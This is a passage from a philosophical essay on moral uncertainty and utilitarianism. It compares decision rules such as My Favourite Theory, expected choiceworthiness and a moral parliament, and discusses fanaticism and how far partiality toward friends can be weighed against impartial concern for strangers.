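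A utilitarian can say we know that Hitler's choice was monstrous on any evidence he could have had, which is a judgment about expected value. That is a good answer if the distant effects of genocide are like those of helping the old lady. If they are complex, the answer depends on whether any reasonable assignment of probabilities could make the expected benefits outweigh millions of murders. Someone who accepts both very wide sets of reasonable probabilities and the maximality rule must either explain why her set is narrower in this case or admit that her view does not condemn the Holocaust. Most people would give up the wide sets or the rule first, and they would be right to trust their conviction that the Holocaust was wrong more than either. A critic will add that the utilitarian should give up utilitarianism too, because a theory on which murder wrongs the victim condemns the Holocaust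 without any forecast of its effects.

### Confidence in the principle and confidence in the forecast

A utilitarian can be accused of dogmatism about the moral principle or about forecasts of an action's effects. Suppose Nora, a donor, has a credence of 0.95 in universal utilitarianism but admits that she has no idea whether bed nets will improve the next thousand years. Another donor, Oscar, has a credence of only 0.6 in the principle, but he puts the probability that resources run out at 0.35 and refuses to discuss that estimate. Nora may be overconfident about morality, but Oscar is dogmatic about population forecasts. If they disagree about where to give, the cause is more likely to be his forecast than her ethics.

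A precise figure isn't dogmatic in itself. Someone can set her credence at 0.35, say that one good study could move it to 0.6, and act on 0.35 only because she has to act on something. Her credence is as precise as Oscar's, but it has little resilience, whereas his is immovable. A wide range can be immovable too, if a person has decided in advance that no study could narrow it and uses her ignorance as an excuse to do whatever she likes.

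The distinction also affects how much cluelessness helps a critic. Doubt about forecasts gives Oscar reason to be less sure which charity is better, but not to lower his 0.6. Only the arguments about Hitler and about whether a theory must be usable bear on the principle itself, and the second is weak.

Rival theories share much of the problem. Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, and Chappell adds that moderate deontologists allow large enough stakes to override their rules. Helen believes in several basic duties, including duties to help others and not to harm them. If she cannot tell whether bed nets help or harm people in the long run, she does not know what these duties require of her. People whose theory lets them give extra weight to their own projects still have to weigh those projects against overall effects that nobody can estimate.

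But when the consequences are unclear, Helen can still say that she promised to help a colleague move on Saturday, or that she owes the man in front of her the truth. A universal utilitarian has no such reasons, since she thinks a promise matters only for its effects. Cluelessness therefore leaves her with less guidance than her rivals have, though it gives her little reason to think they are right.

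## How to act with only partial confidence in utilitarianism

Few careful people can be certain of universal utilitarianism or any of its rivals. Tarsney (2017) adds a further reason for modesty in *Rationality and Moral Risk*. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer to a factual question, the answer falls outside it far more than 10% of the time, and nobody can check moral judgments in the same way. But people with doubts still have to act. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.8 in utilitarianism and 0.2 in a theory that forbids some of the acts utilitarianism requires. Some philosophers think the 0.2 should make no difference to what she does, and the rest disagree about how much difference it should make.

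### Whether moral doubt matters at all

A diner can order factory-farmed meat or a vegetarian dish she would enjoy just as much. She is unsure whether eating the meat is wrong, but every view she takes seriously permits the other option. It seems sensible to order the vegetarian dish, because she then runs no risk of acting wrongly.

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, rejects this kind of reasoning. She accepts that what people ought to do, given what they believe, depends on their beliefs about ordinary facts. But she thinks it usually doesn't depend on their moral beliefs, because the true moral theory applies whether or not they accept it.

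Harman's main argument is about blame. Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is a cure, and it poisons him. She is not to blame, because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. If moral beliefs counted in the same way, a man who did something terrible because he was sure of a false moral view would be blameless for the same reason. Harman thinks he is to blame, so she concludes that moral beliefs cannot count in that way.

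Harman gives the example of Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, he is 10% sure that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If he weighs that risk against the minor wrong of breaking his promise, he may conclude that he should refuse. Harman thinks he should teach his daughter, and that she could reasonably resent him if he didn't.

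Defenders of weighing can agree with her about Bob. Sepielli holds that the probabilities that matter are those a person's reasons support, not how confident he feels. The speeches gave Bob no new facts, and they hardly justify a credence of 0.1. But someone raised in an isolated community might have fairly good reasons for a false moral view, so this reply doesn't cover every case.

Another reply is to separate blame from rationality. Tarsney holds that what it is rational for people to do depends on their beliefs about which acts are worth choosing, whatever they want. If so, it could be irrational for someone to do what he thinks is probably monstrous, even if a false moral view never excuses anyone. This reply seems better because it doesn't require rejecting Harman's claim about blame.

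The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects to the motive behind moral caution. He compares Carla, who is about to bake with a powder that is probably sweetener but may be arsenic, with Martha, who thinks that eating steak is probably fine but may be seriously wrong. Carla should not use the powder. But he thinks that if Martha gives up the steak without valuing the cow's interests, she must care about morality as such, which he considers a fetish. In his view, good people care about honesty or their friends' welfare, rather than about doing whatever turns out to be right.

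Sepielli replies in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* that Martha can care about the cow in proportion to her credence that its interests matter. People also act on partial confidence when they drive to a shop that is probably closed. He adds that a bad motive for following a rule would not show that the rule is false.

Weatherson also argues from self-interest. A man walking home passes a gallery whose art he would not enjoy, and he has slight credence that seeing beautiful things makes a life go better in itself. Weatherson thinks he makes no mistake if he walks past. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply that he could be doing something he enjoys instead. They add that if he had two equally long routes home and only one passed beautiful buildings, he should take that one.

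Their strongest argument is about Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If only doubts about facts should affect her choice, she may have to find out which kind of doubt she has before deciding what to eat, which seems absurd. Doubts about moral truths can matter even if those truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of pi could not have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a 7.

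### Following the likeliest theory

If moral doubt does matter, the simplest rule, known as My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory one thinks most likely to be true. This rule fits how people call themselves utilitarians or Kantians, and it doesn't require comparing how much is at stake according to different theories.

Suppose the woman can save five people by killing one, and the act would have no other effects. In her second theory, lives count as they do in utilitarianism, but the wrong of killing someone is as bad as the loss of a further x lives. Since her credence in utilitarianism is 0.8, My Favourite Theory implies that she should kill the one, however large x is.

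This verdict depends on how she counts theories. If she splits her 0.8 evenly among five versions of utilitarianism that disagree about what welfare is, each gets 0.16. The theory against killing, at 0.2, is then her favourite, and the verdict becomes that she should not kill. But all five versions recommend killing, so their differences should not matter here.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in 2014 by proposing that two theories count as one only if a person is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. This makes nearly everyone's favourite theory very improbable. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism that differ slightly in how much priority they give the worse off. All 98 versions imply that she should accept a slightly smaller total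 of welfare for a more equal distribution. Under My Favourite Theory, she should follow utilitarianism, though she is 98% sure that it is false.

Gustafsson (2022) answers in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that if the 98 versions obviously belong together, there must be some natural way of grouping theories, and the rule can use it. He doesn't say what that way is. He still gives up the rule, but for a different reason.

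Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to read a new argument that will raise one of them to 0.6. She will then choose between a cautious act, worth 4 on both theories, and a bold act, worth 5 on the theory the argument favours and 1 on the other. Under My Favourite Theory, she should choose the bold act whichever way the argument goes. But if the first theory is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of favouring it, so the bold plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory, compared with 4 for the cautious plan. The same is true if the second theory is correct. She therefore follows a plan that she knows is worse than the cautious one, whichever theory is true.

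She could avoid this by committing to a plan in advance, but then she would have to ignore the new argument. Gustafsson shows that several other rules that avoid comparing stakes across theories have the same problem.

### Choosing the act most likely to be right

Another rule, My Favourite Option, is to choose the act that is most likely to be right. It doesn't matter here how many versions of utilitarianism there are, because our credences in them add up whenever they recommend the same act.

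In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) compare the rules using one choice of dinner. Kira likes pork pie best, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She divides her credence among four views.

| View | Credence | Permitted dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 0.4 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of pigs counts, but that of clams is negligible | 0.3 | Linguine with clams |
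| The welfare of all animals counts | 0.1 | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 0.2 | Linguine with clams, lentil curry |

My Favourite Theory recommends the pie. My Favourite Option recommends the clams, which have a 0.5 chance of being permissible, against 0.4 for the pie and 0.3 for the curry. Neither rule takes account of how much is at stake. Kira would lose a little pleasure by ordering the curry if only human welfare counts, but she would do something seriously wrong by ordering the pie if one of the other views is true. Anyone who weighs the stakes will probably recommend the curry, even though it is the dinner least likely to be permissible.

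When someone is unsure which moral view is true, the best choice is sometimes one she knows is wrong. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Susan, who thinks it equally likely that the welfare of chimpanzees matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. One of her options is permissible if chimpanzee welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and the reverse is true of another. A third is slightly wrong either way. She should choose the third, for the same reason that Jill gave John the safe drug, but she couldn't if she picked only acts that might be fully right.

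### Weighing credence against stakes

MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours it. For each theory she takes seriously, a person multiplies the act's choiceworthiness by her credence in that theory. She then adds up the results and chooses the act with the highest sum.

If utilitarianism is true, the woman who can kill one person to save five would save four lives on balance by killing. On the other theory, she would save the same four lives but commit a wrong as bad as the loss of x lives. If refraining has a value of zero, the expected choiceworthiness of killing is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (4 − x) = 4 − 0.2x. She should therefore refrain if x is more than 20, even though she is 80% sure that killing is right.

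That is not an extreme value for x, since anyone who thinks it wrong to kill one person even to save twenty-five must set x above 24. But if killing one person would save a million, she should still do it under this rule unless x is more than about five million. The calculation assumes that a life has the same value on both theories, and it is hard to know how to compare values across theories.

The same reasoning makes people more cautious about lying. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) describes someone who could lie to avoid a trivial awkwardness, and who has a credence of two thirds in utilitarianism and one third in Kant's theory. He supposes that lying is worth 2 and honesty 1 on the utilitarian view, while lying is worth −100 and honesty 10 on the Kantian view. The expected choiceworthiness is then 4 for honesty and −32 for lying. These figures are invented,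 but the person should also tell the truth if the figures are similar, as long as the lie does very little good.

### Why doubters should give more

The rule also commits people who doubt utilitarianism to some of what it requires. Suppose the diner from the start of this section hates the vegetarian dish and gives some credence to a view on which she ought to look after her own interests. She can then no longer be sure that ordering the dish is permissible, and has to weigh an unpleasant meal against the chance of taking part in serious cruelty. If she thinks the two views equally likely, then under the rule she should follow the one on which more is at stake, which is probably the one that condemns eating the meat.

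The same reasoning applies to donations. Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.8 in a view on which she has no moral reason to help strangers and some reason to keep her money. Let G be the stranger's gain and L her own loss. The expected choiceworthiness of giving is 0.2 × (G − L) − 0.8 × L = 0.2G − L, so she should give as long as her loss is less than a fifth of the stranger's gain. Someone certain of utilitarianism would keep giving until the loss equalled the gain, and someone certain of the other view would give nothing, so moral doubt leads the donor to give an amount between the two.

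MacAskill and colleagues argue that having some credence in Peter Singer's argument is not enough by itself to require giving, even though everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, because a person may also have some credence that she has more reason to spend the money on herself. They estimate the stakes using GiveWell's 2016 figure of about $3,200 for each child's life saved. Most people think it would be wrong for someone in a rich country to refuse to spend that much for even a one in ten chance of saving a drowning child. This suggests that at least ten times as much is at stake if Singer is right as if he is wrong, so a credence of about 0.1 in his view is enough to make keeping the money inappropriate. The judgment is much less clear for a one in a hundred chance, so someone whose credence is below 0.01 may be justified in keeping the money.

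Critics object that a rule with such consequences demands too much. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the objection counts the same consideration twice. If Singer's conclusion is implausibly demanding, that is a reason to give it less credence, and the lower credence already reduces what the rule requires. Their answer is convincing when the demand comes from one moral theory, but less so when many improbable theories each demand a little, since a person might accept every credence and still find the combined demand unreasonable.

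The rule does not always favour utilitarian conclusions. A woman who is twenty weeks pregnant may think that the fetus is unlikely to have a right to life, but that abortion would be seriously wrong if it does. The rule might then require her to continue the pregnancy and give the child up for adoption, even if this would be a considerable burden to her. Many utilitarians would disagree. Sepielli mentions plausible arguments that continuing a pregnancy is the morally riskier choice, so which choice is more cautious can depend on which moral views a person considers.

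### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed a method he developed with Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. The delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so chance can't pick something that almost no delegates support. In Bostrom's example, a person with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of his income to research on threats to human survival.

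Suppose the woman's parliament has 80 utilitarian delegates and 20 who oppose killing. If they vote only on whether to kill one person to save five, neither side has anything to offer the other, and the utilitarians win. Now suppose they also vote on a donation that would save twenty lives, which the minority mildly opposes because it would burden her family. Without a deal, the utilitarian delegates expect to save 0.8 × 4 lives from the first vote and 0.8 × 20 from the second, a total of 19.2. If they give up the killing in return for the minority's votes on the donation, they expect to save 20. The minority also prefers the deal, because preventing the killing matters much more to them than stopping the donation.

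The parliament can therefore take account of what matters most under each theory without measuring all of them on one scale. But its decision depends on the agenda: the woman kills if there is one vote, but not if there are two. Newberry and Ord recognise this problem. If the delegates take decisions one at a time, she may end up with a series of choices that every theory ranks below another series. If they settle every choice of her life at once, the problem disappears, but nobody could work out the result.

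The decisions can also go in a circle. Suppose each of three theories has a third of the delegates. The first ranks A above B above C, the second ranks B above C above A, and the third ranks C above A above B. In separate votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Newberry and Ord admit that they have not fully specified the method and that political theorists have no accepted model of an ideal parliament to copy. They still think their method may be easier to use than calculating expected choiceworthiness. This seems right for Kira's dinner, where most delegates would strongly oppose the pie and nobody would much mind the curry. In harder cases, people may imagine the delegates reaching whatever compromise they themselves already favoured.

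### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Expected choiceworthiness has the opposite fault. Under it, if the woman's credence in the theory against killing were one in a million instead of 0.2, she should still refrain from killing one to save five if x were more than four million. For any credence above zero, some value of x is large enough to decide what she should do. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero and any certain benefit, some larger benefit is good enough that a gamble on it at that probability is better than the certain benefit. Someone who maximises expected value would give up saving one person for certain to take a 1 in 10^26 chance of saving 10^27 people, because the gamble saves ten lives in expectation.

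In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) prove that, on their definition of fanaticism, no rule is more fanatical than maximising expected choiceworthiness. Newberry and Ord mention a theory on which killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Almost nobody believes this theory, but someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness and has a small credence in it might have to organise her life around insects.

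Absolute prohibitions make matters worse. If killing is infinitely wrong on one theory, any credence in that theory outweighs any number of lives. If letting people die is infinitely wrong on another theory, then killing and letting die both have an infinitely bad term, and the rule gives no answer. MacAskill and colleagues concede that, if left unsolved, this problem "simply breaks" their rule. They reply that the same problem arises for gambles about ordinary facts, so whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. Baker doubts this because each of the usual solutions has its own drawbacks.

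One solution is to limit how much any theory's stakes can count. Suppose the limit is 100 and a person must choose between two acts. On one theory, in which the person has a credence of 0.49, the first act is better by 100,000. On the other, in which the person has a credence of 0.51, the second act is better by 10,000. Under the limit, both differences count as almost exactly 100, so the person should choose the second act, even though ten times as much is at stake on the first theory, which is nearly as likely.

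Another approach is to ignore very small credences. This requires a cut-off that nobody can justify precisely, and it brings back the problem of counting theories. If the cut-off is 0.01, a person who divides a theory with a credence of 0.02 into three equally likely versions may ignore all of them, because each falls below the cut-off. Similarly, someone who ignores small probabilities of ordinary events may accept a tiny chance of doom in exchange for a near-certain gain of a penny.

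Szabo and colleagues suggest dropping the most extreme judgments before taking an average, or using the median instead. Suppose the woman trims the average in the usual way, discarding a tenth of her credence at each end. This removes half of her 0.2 credence in the theory against killing, so she should refrain only if x is more than 32, instead of 20. If her credence in that theory were 0.1 or less, the theory would have no influence. Under the median rule, she should kill even with a credence of 0.2 in that theory, however large x is. The median is not fanatical, but in this case it ignores stakes as completely as My Favourite Theory does.

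A fourth solution is to leave out theories that one knows to be false. This may solve the problem of the insects. But Baker argues that we don't know absolute prohibitions to be false, since Kant and other serious philosophers have defended them. Nor do we know that we can rule out every theory on which our effects on the distant future matter enormously. Someone could also give every theory equal influence on each decision, but then a theory on which almost nothing matters would have as much influence as Singer's.

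Some philosophers think fanaticism may be right. Kosonen describes a devil who offers a dying person ten happy years instead of one, with a probability of 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999 squared, and so on. Each offer multiplies the reward by ten and barely lowers the probability, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, her chance of surviving is below one in 10^21. To avoid this result, she must hold either that no reward can make up for some small loss of probability, or that a series of improvements can leave her worse off. Both are hard to believe. Kosonen also finds that other principles that support fanaticism conflict with one another.

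Baker points out that people who accept fanaticism would have to study the theories with the highest stakes first, however improbable, which would lead them into comparative religion and mysticism. For most people, this is a strong reason to doubt the rule, even if they cannot say which step in the argument is wrong.

### Whether a strict principle comes back

Weatherson complains that philosophers who reason like this want everyone to act as though their theory were true as soon as we admit that it might be, just as Pascal argued that people should live as believers because God might exist. At ordinary stakes, his complaint seems unfair, because utilitarianism influences what the donor does roughly in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. With a credence of 0.2, she stops giving at a fifth of the loss that a convinced utilitarian would accept.

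The complaint has more force when the stakes have no limit. Baker calls a theory amplified if it gives the same verdicts as another but attaches far more importance to them. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.01 in a version of utilitarianism on which everything matters a thousand times as much as on other theories, and 0.99 in the theory against killing. The expected choiceworthiness of killing one person to save five is then 0.01 × 4,000 + 0.99 × (4 − x), so she should kill unless x is more than about 44. She would be acting as a strict utilitarian although she is 99% sure that utilitarianism is false. An amplified version of the theory against killing would have the opposite effect. Since the amplified and ordinary versions of a theory agree on every verdict, she can hardly use cases to decide how much credence each deserves.

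Maximising expected choiceworthiness is itself an exact rule with no exceptions. Someone who follows it can be as certain of it as Irene is of utilitarianism, with no better reason. If she instead has a credence of 0.7 in it and 0.3 in a rule that caps the stakes, she needs a further rule to weigh the two. Baker notes that when one theory's stakes are enormous, the choice between the two rules also matters far more according to the uncapped rule. Weighing the rules by their stakes would therefore tend to bring fanaticism back.

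Baker suggests that we may be able to stop this regress by holding that the correct rule of choice applies to people whether or not they believe it. Harman could then ask why the correct moral theory doesn't also apply regardless of belief, in which case doubts about morality wouldn't matter either. One answer is that moral doubts can be impossible to separate from doubts about facts, as Sophie's doubts about chickens show, while doubts about how to weigh probabilities are easier to separate. But the diner could also be unsure whether to weigh the risk of cruelty at all, and it is hard to see why that doubt shouldn't matter when her doubt about the meat matters so much.

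## How precisely impartiality can be weighed against other values

To maximise expected choiceworthiness, a person needs a credence in each moral theory and a common scale for comparing what is at stake under each. The scale is harder to justify than the credences. Suppose Ruth is fairly sure, but not certain, of universal utilitarianism and wants to know how much more, if at all, she should care about her friends than about strangers.

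### Doubts that point the same way

MacAskill and colleagues think Ruth should care somewhat more about her friends than about strangers. Even someone confident that everyone's welfare counts equally should have some credence that her friends' welfare counts for more, and almost none that strangers' welfare does. So if Ruth can give the same benefit to a friend or to a stranger, she should give it to the friend. But she should give his welfare less extra weight than she would if she were sure that friends count for more.

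They apply the same reasoning to other values. Some plausible theories give extra weight to people who are badly off, or to relieving suffering, and hardly any give these less weight than utilitarians do. Some theories value great art or a well-preserved natural environment for its own sake, and no reasonable theory treats these as bad in themselves. A utilitarian who followed all this advice would often act like Helen, who believes in several basic duties, but would still think that total welfare is probably all that matters.

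It is hard to deny that Ruth should have some credence in partiality. Much ordinary partiality makes sense on utilitarian grounds, because people know their friends' needs, and evolution may explain some of the rest. These are reasons for Ruth to lower her credence in partiality, but not to 0.

Some people think Ruth has more reason to help her friend than to help a stranger, while others think only that she is allowed to favour him. Only her credence in the first view gives her friend extra weight when she calculates expected choiceworthiness, because on the second view she does nothing worse if she helps the stranger.

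Hardly anyone thinks that strangers' welfare matters more than friends' welfare, but many people think that favouring a friend is sometimes wrong. If Ruth is awarding a public grant, she should give substantial credence to the view that choosing her friend would be corrupt, so her moral uncertainty gives her reasons both for and against doing so. The argument works best for how she uses her own time and money.

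The argument also has the awkward implication that if a person has a slight credence that people of her own nation or race count for more, and an even smaller credence that other people do, she should favour her own group a little. The only good answer is that the case for counting race is so bad that the credence should be almost 0. That seems right, but it means the argument has little force until we know how good the case for partiality to friends is.

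### How much extra weight

Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.8 in impartiality and 0.2 in a view on which a friend's welfare counts ten times as much as a stranger's. If a unit of welfare for a stranger has a value of 1 on both views, a unit for her friend has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, so her friend's welfare counts 2.8 times as much as a stranger's.

But she could equally suppose that a unit for her friend has a value of 1 on both views. A unit for a stranger is then worth 1 if impartiality is true and 0.1 if it is not, so its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. Her friend now counts only 1/0.82, or about 1.22, times as much as a stranger. Her credences and what she should do on each view are the same in both calculations. The table shows her friend's weight relative to a stranger's for several credences.

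| Credence in impartiality | Stranger's value fixed | Friend's value fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 1.56 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 1.37 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.10 |

If Ruth can say only that her credence in impartiality is between 0.6 and 0.9, and doesn't know which value to hold fixed, her friend's weight could be anything from about 1.1 to 4.6. The choice of which value to fix matters more if the partial view is stronger. If her friend counts a hundred times as much as a stranger on that view, and her credence in impartiality is 0.8, his weight is 20.8 with the stranger's value fixed and just under 1.25 with his own value fixed. With his own value fixed, his weight can never exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25, however extreme the partial view is.

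MacAskill and colleagues describe a change of mind that makes sense of both calculations. A woman who used to think that her relationships made her friends' and family's welfare more valuable comes to think that everyone's counts equally. She may have decided that relationships add no value, so her friends matter less than she thought, or she may have come to see everyone as a kind of brother or sister, so strangers matter more. Disappointment would be fitting in the first case and perhaps a sense of wonder in the second. MacAskill and colleagues call the first theory Benthamite utilitarianism and the second kinship utilitarianism. The kinship theory is an amplified version of the Benthamite one, with the same verdicts but higher stakes.

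Ruth may be able to work out which version she believes from her reasons for accepting impartiality. The Benthamite version fits better if impartiality's simplicity persuaded her, and the kinship version fits better if she was struck by how arbitrary it is that these people and not others became her friends. She may well have been persuaded by both. If she divides her 0.8 equally between the two versions, her friend's weight is about 1.39. If she gives 0.7 to the Benthamite version and only 0.1 to the kinship version, the weight is about 1.95, well below the 2.8 it would be without the kinship version.

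The kinship version influences her decision more than her credence in it alone would, because its stakes are higher. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) finds it somewhat plausible that the higher-stakes version will mostly decide what to do. He adds that this depends on the person's credences, since letting a tiny credence in high stakes decide would be fanatical.

When someone doubts utilitarianism in more than one way, it can be unclear even whom to favor. Suppose Ruth's credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism, 0.2 in the view that friends count ten times as much as strangers, and 0.2 in the view that badly off people count ten times as much as people doing well. She can help a friend who is doing well or a stranger who is badly off. If the stranger's value is the same on all three views, her friend counts 0.6 + 2 + 0.02 = 2.62 times as much as the stranger, but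 if her friend's value is the same on all three, the stranger counts 2.62 times as much as her friend.

### The two-envelopes problem

Ruth's problem resembles an old puzzle. Two sealed envelopes contain money, one twice as much as the other, and a man picks one at random. He reasons that the other envelope is equally likely to hold double his amount or half of it. On average, then, it holds 1.25 times as much, so he should swap. But once he has swapped, by the same reasoning he should swap back.

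His mistake is to use "the amount in my envelope" as a unit, because it stands for a different sum in each possibility. Counting in dollars removes the puzzle. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, swapping is equally likely to gain him $10 or lose him $10. Ruth gets 2.8 when she counts in units of a stranger's welfare and 1.22 when she counts in units of her friend's, but she has no agreed moral unit, comparable to dollars, to use instead.

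The problem is most serious when people ask how much animals count. MacAskill and colleagues describe Harry, who is choosing between chicken and a vegetarian dish he would enjoy less. On his ordinary moral view, a unit of human welfare is worth 10,000 times as much as a unit of animal welfare. He also has some credence that they are worth the same. That could be because animals matter far more than he thought, or because humans matter far less. They give each dinner these values:

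| Dinner | Ordinary view | Equality, human value fixed | Equality, animal value fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

Harry should order the vegetarian dish if his credence in equality is above about 0.9% when human value is held fixed, but only if it is above about 98.9% when animal value is held fixed. Almost every credence a thoughtful person might have lies between these figures, so in practice what he should order depends on which value is fixed.

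Some doubts about animals are factual, and for these there may be a fixed unit. Someone who wonders how intense a chicken's pain is can compare it with her own pain, which she knows directly. That comparison doesn't help her decide whether equally intense pains matter equally.

### Looking for a common measure

One way to compare two theories is to find something they value equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is sure that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does. It is natural for her to give a unit of welfare the same value whether or not beauty has any, which puts both theories on one scale. This method works well for theories that differ on a single point. But Ruth's two views could be matched on the value of helping a friend or on the value of helping a stranger, and the views themselves don't determine which.

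Sepielli once hoped that two theories' shared ranking of some acts would be enough to put them on a common scale, but he now accepts that it is not. Suppose one theory adds up people's welfare and another adds up the square roots of each person's welfare. Both agree that raising two people from 16 units to 25 does twice as much good as raising one. If we treat raising one person as equally valuable on both theories, 1 unit of value on the square-root theory equals 9 on the other. But the theories also agree that raising two people from 64 to 73 does twice as much good as raising one. If we equate the value of raising one person in this case, 1 unit equals about 16.5 instead, because the square root rises by only about 0.54.

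Assuming that theories share values can also lead to a contradiction. MacAskill and colleagues imagine three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth the same as a unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth the same as a unit of beauty. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each kind of unit has the same value in every theory, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure.

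Sepielli now thinks that the comparison is sometimes part of what a person has in mind. He describes a student who learns how factory farms work and begins to suspect that they are as bad as cruelty to people. She thinks that factory farming might be terrible, not that cruelty to people might be fairly harmless, so the value of human suffering clearly stays fixed for her. Sepielli admits that other comparisons are impossible or too rough to be useful. Ruth's may be one of the rough ones, since she can easily imagine changing her mind in either way.

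MacAskill and colleagues defend a universal scale on which choiceworthiness is a real quantity, like mass, so one moral theory can assign more of it to an act than another does. Two physical theories can assign different masses to the same object, and it seems to make sense to imagine a world just like ours in which everything is twice as massive. This explains what a comparison between theories could mean, but it does not supply the numbers. They say we have to find those in the usual way, from intuitions about cases and general arguments. But we cannot use cases to choose between the Benthamite and kinship versions, so Ruth has to rely on feelings about whether friends matter less than she thought or strangers matter more.

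A third method ignores the theories' content and rescales their values to give them equal influence. It makes the variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean, the same for each theory. Suppose Ruth can do nothing, give a unit of welfare to her friend or give a unit to a stranger. These options are worth 0, 1 and 1 on the impartial view and 0, 10 and 1 on the partial one. Equalizing the variances means dividing the partial figures by about 9.5, and at a credence of 0.8 in impartiality her friend then counts about 1.23 times as much as a stranger. If she could also give a unit to each of ten strangers, her friend would count about 2.58 times as much as a stranger.

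To avoid this, Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed equalising the variance over all possible options, not just those a person has. But there are infinitely many possible options, and the Encyclopedia notes that there may be no principled way to decide how much each should count.

MacAskill and colleagues use equal variance only to decide what to do when theories cannot be compared. They think that it and similar methods have implausible results as accounts of how theories compare. Suppose someone holds a theory that ignores animals, on which a hundred people are worth 100 in total. She then comes to think that 800 animals alongside them are worth a further 400. If we fit her new theory into the old range, the total is still 100 and the people are worth only 20, so she would have to believe that people matter less because animals matter too.

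### The case that no comparison exists

Some philosophers, including Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden, think the search for a common measure cannot succeed. One argument is that a theory's numbers, like Harsanyi's utilities, only represent how the theory ranks gambles, so we can multiply them all by 1,000 without changing anything it recommends. If a theory is nothing more than its rankings, it makes no sense to ask whether one unit on the impartial view equals one on the partial view.

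Hedden also argues that even natural comparisons between moral theories have absurd results. Suppose a government policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average welfare, so that total welfare doubled. If a unit of total welfare counts the same as a unit of average welfare, someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness should favour the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999% sure that average welfare is what matters.

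MacAskill and colleagues answer that higher stakes ought to have more influence. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would dominate the decision, but nobody would argue for that reason that the end of the world must be less bad than it seems. They also note that people often compare moral views, as when someone says that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong and Jane thinks it is an abomination. A sceptic can reply that such remarks only report how each person ranks the act among wrongs. But if so, it would be hard to explain why avoiding an act that is probably harmless but might be a grave wrong seems sensible.

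Their examples show that some comparisons between theories make sense, but not that all do. The Encyclopedia notes that some theories don't measure wrongness on a scale. Kant's theory sorts acts into those that satisfy its basic principle and those that violate it, and doesn't allow for the claim that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Few people who think friends count for more have a number in mind either, so Ruth's "ten times" may be more precise than the view it is supposed to represent.

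If Ruth has no common measure for comparing her two views, she can still choose to help her friend when both people would gain the same amount, because doing so is at least as good on every view and better on one. But if the stranger would gain even 1% more, the impartial view favours helping him and the partial view favours helping her friend, so this reasoning does not settle the choice.

### Ranges of credence and ranges of welfare

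Few people could say why their credence in impartiality is 0.8 instead of 0.75. Sepielli thinks that someone who assigns probabilities to moral claims can use a range instead of a precise number, as a donor might for the effects of her gift. If Ruth's range is 0.6 to 0.9, and she prefers an act only when it comes out ahead throughout the range, she may sometimes help either person. This happens when the stranger would gain between 1.9 and 4.6 times as much as her friend if the stranger's value is fixed, or between 1.10 and 1.56 times as much if her friend's value is fixed.

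A utilitarian with no moral doubts may also have to work with ranges. Suppose she thinks that a day in a cage reduces a hen's welfare by somewhere between 0.001 and 0.1 units, and she can't be more exact. She can either spare some hens one such day each or give a person 10 units. Sparing 50 hens is worth at most 5 units, so she should help the person. Sparing 20,000 is worth at least 20, so she should help the hens. Sparing 500 is worth anywhere from 0.5 to 50, so her principle doesn't settle which she should do. Impartiality requires her to give equal weight to equal amounts of welfare, but it doesn't help her find out which amounts are equal.

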